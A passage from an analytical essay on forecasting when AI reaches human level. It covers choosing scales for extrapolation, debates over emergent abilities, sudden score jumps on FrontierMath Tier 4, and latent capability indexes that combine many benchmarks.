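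Xu and Shulman knew that these trends would exceed physical limits. They were showing what the straight-line forecast assumes. They also left out the growing share of the economy that goes into AI, and including it would have made the result even larger.

The evolution of intelligent life used far fewer than 10^76 operations. Erdil's upper limit, mentioned earlier, was 10^45. At the rates above, available computation grows about 800-fold in twenty years. If every 800-fold increase covered 5% of the distance, an AI project with as much computation as all of evolution would be only about 45% of the way to human level.

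Xu and Shulman therefore rejected the assumption that every order of magnitude covers the same share of the distance to human-level AI. If AI needs far fewer than 53 more orders of magnitude, and the experts were right that twenty years of growth had covered only 5% of the distance, then later orders of magnitude must cover much more of it than earlier ones.

The argument is strongest against the 372-year estimate. The veterans' median of 142 years implies about 10^43 operations, which is extremely high but within Erdil's limit. The shorter medians don't lead to absurd totals on these assumptions. Xu and Shulman worried about these because rapidly rising spending had driven some of the recent progress. The computation used for the largest models had grown tenfold a year for several years, and that growth could not continue for another thirty years.

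### Chimpanzees and the last stretch

Xu and Shulman cite evolution as a precedent for late progress. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size, but few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level. An observer who judged progress by ability would therefore have seen most of it happen near the end.

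This comparison also depends on the choice of unit. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so the 90% figure is correct only if we count brain growth in orders of magnitude. That is reasonable here, because Xu and Shulman count computation the same way.

Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. In the 2019 conversation, he told AI Impacts that an individual human without culture is not much better than a chimpanzee. He thought modest improvements in abilities such as watching and copying others took humans past a threshold, after which they could accumulate inventions over generations. If so, much of the gap came from what people later learned from one another, and the extra brain tissue contributed less than it seems.

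That weakens the comparison as evidence about computation. It is less reassuring for anyone who expects steady progress, because a small improvement that crosses a threshold can still have an enormous effect. AI models also learn from text people have already written, so they don't have to build a culture from nothing.

### Whether progress follows the logarithm of inputs

The investment example alone does not refute Hanson, because he already measures inputs on a logarithmic scale. In a discussion of brain emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains), he converted three centuries of AI progress into twenty doublings of the world economy, at one doubling every fifteen years. He reasoned that if emulations made the economy double every month, the last ten doublings would take ten months. He measured the remaining distance in doublings and used the current growth rate to convert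 it into centuries.

Both sides therefore accept that inputs grow exponentially. They disagree about whether each doubling brings the same amount of progress.

Hanson expected exponential growth in hardware to automate work at a roughly constant rate. That would happen if the computation needed to automate a job ranged over many orders of magnitude, with a similar number of jobs at each. Every tenfold increase in computing power would then make about as many new jobs automatable as the one before.

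The opposite view is that many jobs require a substantial part of a human brain. Perception and movement use a large share of it, and natural selection favors keeping brains small because they use a lot of energy. If most jobs need between 5% and 100% of a brain's computing power, they all lie within a factor of twenty, and AI would cross that range in about ten years at the rate of price decline that Xu and Shulman used. Automation would look slow for decades and then happen very quickly. A defender of the even spread can answer that there is no obvious reason for so many jobs to be just below the limit of what people can do.

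Hanson also argued that intelligence consists of many specialized tools, and that innovation is mostly an accumulation of small improvements. He gave the example of locomotives, whose record performance rose fairly smoothly from around 1800. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough that takes AI all the way to human level. But it doesn't show that the pace is constant, because smooth growth can also accelerate, as it does for an investment growing by 10% a year.

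### If computation is not the bottleneck

One could also defend the long estimate by denying that computation set the pace of progress. Perhaps researchers didn't know how to build human-level AI and wouldn't have known even with unlimited hardware. If the necessary ideas arrive at a steady rate, computation might grow 10^53-fold over the next 372 years without human-level AI requiring that growth. Comparisons with evolution would then not refute the estimate, because they put an upper bound on the computation needed, not on the time researchers need to find those ideas.

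Hanson can't easily use this defense, because the explanation he favored for algorithmic progress makes computation a cause of it. He once asked why algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware, and he favored the explanation that better hardware lets researchers try more ideas.

Shulman argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that hardware accounted for more of the progress. But even a constant number of researchers produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in their number does not show that their work mattered little.

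Experiments with chess programs show how hard it is to separate progress in hardware from progress in algorithms. A modern chess engine could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware seems more important by that test. But the programs of 1995 could not have reached the standard of 2015 with any practical amount of computation, so algorithms mattered more for reaching that standard.

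Hanson's estimate requires each doubling of inputs to add an equal share of progress all the way to human level, even far beyond the computation that evolution used. If he drops the assumption that computation drives progress, he needs another factor that has driven it so far and will keep driving it at the same rate.

Xu and Shulman's argument holds only if past progress came mainly from computation or from things that grow along with it, and if evolution is a fair guide to the computation required. Our existence doesn't rule out that evolution was lucky, because nobody would be around to ask the question on planets where it failed. Xu and Shulman doubted that such luck makes the task look much easier than it is, partly because evolution has produced similar abilities independently in different species.

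The assumption about evolution has a lot of room for error. If evolution had been a trillion times luckier than average, the limit would rise from 10^45 to 10^57 operations, which is still far below 10^76. The assumption about computation is easier to dispute.

### How much acceleration would matter

This is an argument against straight-line extrapolation, but it doesn't give another date for human-level AI. To estimate one, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly progress is accelerating.

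Suppose the amount of progress made per year doubles at a fixed interval d. If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in the last twenty years, the time left is

T = d × log₂(1 + (2^(20/d) − 1) / f) − 20

The table applies this to some of the answers that Hanson received.

| Covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
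| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 | 11 |

Even mild acceleration shortens the estimated wait from centuries to decades and makes the original judgment less important. If the pace doubles every five years, answers of 5% and 10% give waits only five years apart.

People relying on memory might not notice acceleration as mild as that in the third column. If the pace doubles every twenty years, a field makes only about 1.4 times as much progress in the second half of a twenty-year period as in the first. If it doubles every five years, the ratio is four to one, which would be hard to miss. The researchers' 2012 reports of no change are therefore evidence against rapid acceleration before that date, but not against slow acceleration or a later change.

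Language is the easiest of Hanson's subfields to check. Cardie's answer of 20% in 2013 implies human-level performance in 2093 at a constant pace, in 2033 if the pace doubled every ten years, and in 2024 if it doubled every five. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, released in 2025, full marks for reading and writing in the assessment described in the previous section.

There has been progress in Mitchell's subfield too. Some of her early work used puzzles about changing strings of letters by analogy, and by about 2023 an OpenAI model could solve nine out of ten chosen at random. Those puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, and it would be wrong to judge the whole survey by the subfields where AI has done best. Robotic grasping, for example, is much harder to score. But the method's estimate of 80 years for language was badly wrong, and language is one of the most important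 subfields on the list.

More recent evidence also points to acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months.

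If AI progress depends on growing inputs, it can slow when their growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that slower growth in computation would delay, from 2029 to 2033, the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time. For this reason, some forecasters measure the distance to human-level AI in computation instead of years.

### Where the scale starts

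Measured quantities raise the same problem as judged fractions. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the unit is the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is still very small, so extending it in a straight line gives an estimate of centuries, as Hanson's fractions did. The podcast's point was that no existing trend, including those that seem to lead to 2027 or 2030, can simply be extended to the full automation of remote work.

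Taking logarithms does not always settle which unit to use, because a logarithmic scale needs a meaningful zero, which many measures of AI's usefulness, unlike money, lack. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies to forecast when AI will automate coding. Since a factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference, they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend.

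Suppose AI made engineers 1.25 times as fast last year and 1.5 times as fast this year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will make them five times as fast. The table shows three ways of counting this progress.

| Unit | Years left | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup factor | 14 | 1.75 |
| Logarithm of the factor | 6.6 | 1.80 |
| Logarithm of the factor minus 1 | 3 | 2.00 |

Both logarithmic scales assume exponential growth, but the ordinary one gives a wait more than twice as long as the last one. Going from 1.25 to 1.5 is only a 20% increase in the engineers' total speed, which is what the ordinary scale measures, but on the last scale it is a doubling of what AI contributes, from 0.25 to 0.5.

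We can choose between the scales by comparing their forecasts for next year with the measured speedup. A speedup of 2.00 would be good evidence for the last scale, if the companies can measure it accurately enough. A speedup near 1.8 would count against that scale, but would hardly help us choose between the estimates of 14 and 6.6 years.

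## Telling a jump in ability from a jump in the score

Even on the right scale, a forecast can go wrong if the score doesn't rise in step with the ability it measures. Ability can improve steadily while the score stays near zero for years and then climbs very quickly. A forecaster who extrapolates from the flat part will expect a very long wait, while one who uses the steep part may expect too short a wait.

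### How steady progress produces a sudden rise

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the answer to a test question is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
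|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As the model's accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, it makes three fewer mistakes per answer and its score rises by 11 points. Going from 80% to 99% eliminates fewer than two mistakes per answer but raises the score by 80 points.

Now suppose a model's accuracy per token rose from 50% to 60% in the past year, and human level means getting 90% of answers entirely right, which requires about 99% accuracy per token. Extrapolating the share of correct answers in percentage points gives 176 years to human level, while extrapolating accuracy per token in percentage points gives 3.9 years. Extrapolating the logarithm of the error rate per token instead gives 16 years, so the estimate also depends on the scale used for per-token performance.

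The estimate also depends on the size of the test. With 100 questions, the model has about an even chance of getting none right in either year, and the estimated wait is then infinite.

Scores on short answers can jump as well. On a multiple-choice question, graders usually give a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. If the right option's probability rises from 20% to 30% while the most probable wrong option stays at 28%, the grade goes from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that when a benchmark reports only how often a model's continuous score Z exceeds some threshold, Z can rise smoothly with the size of the model while the reported ability jumps from 0 to 1.

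### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the observed jumps arise in this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities.

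One of their examples was a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then the score rose sharply. Another was Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with roughly eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the big architectural changes they had suggested. A forecaster who extended GPT-3's flat line would have predicted that larger models would also do no better than chance.

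Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could hide progress. On six of the tasks, small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was the main cause. They started from the calculation in the table above, in which accuracy per token rises smoothly as models grow, and tested it in three ways.

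The researchers had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers four or five digits long, the share that were entirely correct rose suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers entirely right.

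"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the paper replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

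Finally, they produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, they gave a model credit only if it correctly classified several handwritten characters in a row.

The first and third experiments are good evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump. The 92% is harder to interpret, because it would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also said they were not ruling out real emergent abilities. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that their paper does not explain how to predict which metric will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

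Some jumps remain when the metric changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on twelve tests with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored two of those four with continuous measures, including the Brier score, and performance was still no better than chance until the loss reached that level.

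After that point the scores climbed gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Forecasters still can't extrapolate a rate from the flat part. They could use the loss to see that the bend is close, but only for models trained on the same text and tokenized the same way, since loss values are not otherwise comparable.

Developers start each training run from random values and usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of different starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump just because the run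 at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also found two groups among 80 partly retrained copies of a small language model taking MMLU. Much of the difference between those groups was whether a copy had relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format, rather than the general knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure.

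In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models during training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. At the same time, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

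This is strong evidence of a real, sudden change. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the researchers mostly followed one test item at a time. The leaps also came at different times in different training runs. A benchmark that averages over hundreds of skills could rise smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

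### When only a complete answer counts

A person who needs a ten-digit sum cannot use an answer with nine correct digits, and a program with one fatal bug or a proof with one false step is often unusable too. For these users, a rise from 11% to 90% in fully correct answers is as important as it looks, even if accuracy per token improved smoothly. Partial credit is a better guide to usefulness when people can easily find and fix the mistakes, as with a draft translation.

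Forecasters can deal with this by extrapolating the continuous measure and then converting the result into the all-or-nothing score. Suppose the error rate per token halves every year, starting at 20%. The share of entirely correct answers then rises from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from the first two scores would expect to reach 90% in another 2.3 years, but it would take almost a year longer than that.

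The conversion also depends on answer length. At 99% accuracy per token, a model gets 90% of ten-token answers entirely right, but only 37% of hundred-token answers. Reaching 90% on the longer answers takes 99.9% accuracy per token, so users with long tasks may have to wait years after models can do short ones reliably.

### The rise on FrontierMath's hardest tier

FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of 48 problems. Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra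 scored 97.6%.

The two scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Date | Problems solved | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | −2.71 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Later in 2025 | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First half of 2026 | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 3.69 |

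The total rise is 91 percentage points, or 6.4 logits. The last step accounts for 60 of those points and 4.2 of those logits, more than the first two steps together on either scale, so the final jump remains after switching to logits. Its size in logits is uncertain, though, because Astra missed only one problem. If Astra had missed two, its logit would have been 2.97, and if it had missed none, its logit would have been infinite.

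The last step also includes a change in the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another 7 in June 2026. Errors like these can hold scores down. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports the discovery in January that several OpenAI models had not received credit for a correct answer because of a grading fault. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions also contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating.

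We can put a rough limit on how much the revision contributed. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven problems that Epoch AI removed, dropping them would raise its score from 38% to 44%. If it had also answered all twelve corrected problems correctly but received no credit, crediting those answers would raise its score to 73%. Even in this extreme case, Astra scores 24 points, or 2.7 logits, higher. Running the older models on the revised problems would be a better test.

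A score can also jump because the problems are close together in difficulty. Suppose a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability, and its ability rises by one unit a year. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the score takes three and a half years to go from 6.3% to 97.6%. If the standard deviation is a third of a unit, the same rise in score takes 14 months, as it did on Tier 4, even though ability grows no faster.

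Epoch AI reserved Tier 4 for exceptionally difficult problems and put the rest in Tiers 1–3, so some bunching in difficulty is likely. A test with a wide range of difficulty, or a scale that combines several benchmarks, would show progress over a longer period.

### Counting a jump in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts measures jumps in many technologies by calculating how long the same improvement would have taken on the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

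This is naive linear extrapolation applied to the past. The size of the jump is the estimated wait from the old level to the new one minus the actual wait, so it also depends on the choice of scale. In the first section's example, a system went from 20% to 50% in a year. Suppose it reaches 90% one year after that. It is then 0.33 years ahead of the trend in percentage points, 0.58 years ahead in logits, and 2.42 years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate, but 0.36 years behind on the logarithm of the score.

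AI Impacts found the same effect in real data. In 2012, an image-recognition program called AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of the pictures in the ImageNet competition, where every entrant in the previous two years had mislabeled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equaled three years of progress when measured by the error rate, four when measured by its logarithm and six when measured by one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts considers the last two measures more plausible, but two years of earlier results were too few to show the shape of the trend.

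The assumed shape of the trend can matter far more than that. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the *Great Eastern*, a huge nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising.

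AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. That share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018.

### Checking a sudden rise

A forecaster can begin by looking for a continuous score. FrontierMath gives no partial credit, but running a model many times shows how often it solves each problem. A single run can miss an improvement from one success in ten attempts to five. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4, and in one of those runs it solved a problem that no model had solved before. The number of problems that any model has ever solved can also be an early sign of progress. It had reached nine when the best single run had solved six, although it also grows because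 people run more tests.

The forecaster should then check how widely the items vary in difficulty by comparing results on easier and harder tests. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, so for AI the tiers were closer in difficulty than their descriptions suggest. Plenty of mathematics is also harder than Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. A low score is expected on problems chosen because nobody had solved them, but it shows that a forecaster can infer little from a score of 97.6% about how much of a subject is still beyond AI.

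More computation per attempt can raise a score without any change in the model. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit on FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Extra attempts help too. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. When First Proof (2026) tested systems on ten research problems in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same budget or report the cost next to the score.

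Leaked problems are another possible cause. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If leaks had helped OpenAI's models, those models should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones, though the difference is not statistically significant. The revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the withheld ones should remain, unless Epoch AI has since shared more. Astra missed at most one of them, which makes it very unlikely that OpenAI's access explains its score.

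A model can also find a shortcut without any leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed. The rules allow models to look up papers, so the answer counted, but the problem was easier than Epoch AI had thought.

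## Joining benchmarks that saturate into one long scale

FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated within fourteen months of its launch, so it can't measure how fast AI improved in 2023, when every model would have scored near zero, or how fast AI will improve in 2028. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which leaves a forecaster with a handful of useful results from each.

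A latent capability scale joins many benchmarks into one long series. Researchers use a large collection of scores to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The ability is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The series can run for many years because harder benchmarks replace easier ones as they saturate.

### How overlapping models link two tests

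The formula is the S-shaped curve from the first section:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In testing, it gives the chance that a student answers one question correctly. AI researchers often apply it to the average score on a whole benchmark, since many benchmarks lack results for each question.

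The slope, α, determines how long a benchmark stays useful. A model's score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39/α units of capability. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year, they cross that range in two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and in one year on a benchmark with a slope of 8.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are released in that order, a year apart. Model A took only an easy test, model B took both the easy test and a hard one, and model C took only the hard one.

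| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

The last column comes from four steps:

1. Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0 and its slope to 1. Model A scored 50%, so its capability is 0.
2. Model B's 88% on the easy test is 2 logits, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B's 27% on the hard test is −1 logit. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is one unit above model B, at 3.
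4. Model C's 73% on the hard test is 1 logit, so its capability is 4.

Models A and C have no test in common, but we can now say they are four units apart. We can also predict that model C would score 98% on the easy test and model A about 5% on the hard one.

The weak point is the assumption in step 3. One overlapping model can determine the hard test's difficulty for a given slope, but not the slope itself. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the same scores give the hard test a difficulty of 2.5 and model C a capability of 3, so progress slows from two units in the first year to one in the second instead of staying steady.

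In principle, giving model C the easy test would show which slope is right. The model should score 98% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 2. But a few faulty questions, like those in MMLU, could hide a difference of three points. A better check would use several more models that score in the middle of the range on both tests.

### The Rosetta Stone paper

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The formula contains no dates or information about computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

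The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling all of them and halving every slope. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

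The predicted scores are typically off by about ten percentage points. Some of the errors follow a pattern that one number per model cannot capture. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the photo benchmark. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them, and scores on the flat part of the curve contain little information.

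From 2023 on, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers refitted the statistical model a hundred times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, to test how much this rate depends on the selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Including the sparse data from before 2023 changed the rate more, lowering it to 0.42.

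They also checked whether developers had inflated the scale by training for popular tests. Models measured 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported than on others of similar age. That difference is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size.

To test the method as a forecasting tool, the researchers took the trend up to September 2024 and extended it in a straight line. The forecast was slightly too low for the models of the following year. They had chosen the date to make the test as hard as possible, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but one backtest over one year is weak evidence for the accuracy of a three-year forecast.

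The forecast for October 2028 extends the trend by three years, to a capability of about 4.4. That is three more steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Since few readers know what 4.4 units would mean in practice, the researchers converted capability into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Using about 60% of the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, they fitted this formula:

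time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Across the remaining models, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. By this formula, a yearly gain of 0.55 capability units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

The paper forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks have 168 hours each, because the formula gives minutes and the result comes to 17 weeks only at that length. The forecast is therefore about 2,850 hours of human work, or 71 weeks at 40 hours a week, with an interval of 11 to 126 weeks.

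The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of three hours, so the forecast assumes that the relationship holds for tasks almost a thousand times longer. Small errors in capability also become large errors in the time horizon. An extra 0.1 units of capability, only about two months of progress, lengthens the time horizon by 45%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

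Epoch AI keeps a version of this scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks. To make the numbers readable, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the thirteen models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026, and found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year. For earlier models and later ones without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the rate was 6 points a year.

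Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the interval. The Rosetta Stone forecast, converted into points, gives about 166. AI progress may be speeding up again, but Fable 5.2 is only one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues note.

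This also affects the starting point of an extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster sets the endpoint at 190 and assumes progress of 14 points a year. The wait is 1.1 years counting from the record of 174, or 1.6 years counting from the trend line. Unless the next few models also land above the trend line, it is usually the safer starting point, because a record is partly luck.

A model's score can change after its release. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 points, but in November its score was 169. At the current rate, three points are more than two months of progress. Between the two scores, Epoch AI replaced its fitting method with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible scores for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-founded uncertainty as the reason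 for the change. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it probably explains only part of Astra's rise.

A score of 100% is infinite in logits, so a method that works in logits has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% gives 4.6 logits, and 99.9% gives 6.9. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice matters more as the best models, which are at the end of the trend line, get perfect scores on more tests.

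Lee also calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. For forecasting progress in one kind of work, the narrower index is better if it has enough tests, since the general index can rise because of gains in other subjects.

Indexes built from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Anthropic runs its own version of the index on mostly internal tests, and too few scores link it to the public index to compare the two directly (see *Epoch AI*).

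### Adding a human level

The index has no natural zero. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every score without changing any prediction, so a model with 174 points is not 16% more capable than one with 150. The index also has no maximum and no point that marks human ability. If a forecaster sets human level at 190, the model with 174 points has covered 92% of the distance from zero, but that percentage is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. The model has covered 75% of the distance from GPT-4, which had 126 points, to human level.

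Adding a human level to the scale by giving people the same tests and applying the same formula can produce contradictory answers. Suppose that a group of people scores 88% on both tests in the two-test example. The easy test puts them at 2, a level that AI reached a year before model C, while the hard test puts them at 5, which is half a year away at two units a year.

Both calculations are correct. The scale places the hard test three units above the easy one because it is that much harder for models, but the two tests are equally hard for these people. Epoch AI's index has the same property, since it measures models against other language models, according to *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). An adult who finds visual puzzles easy and graduate chemistry impossible cannot be placed at a single point on a scale based on models that show the opposite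 pattern.

A forecaster can choose the tests closest to the work in question and use only those to set the human level. The estimate depends on which tests are chosen, so it is worth repeating with another set. If the estimates differ widely, "human level" is not one point on this scale.

The endpoint can also come from another measure that already has a human unit, such as the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If the endpoint is a time horizon eight times the current one, AI needs three doublings, or 15 points, which would take 1.1 years at the current rate. This assumes that a doubling still corresponds to 5 points at scores far above those on which Epoch AI measured the relationship.

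### Whether equal steps are equal

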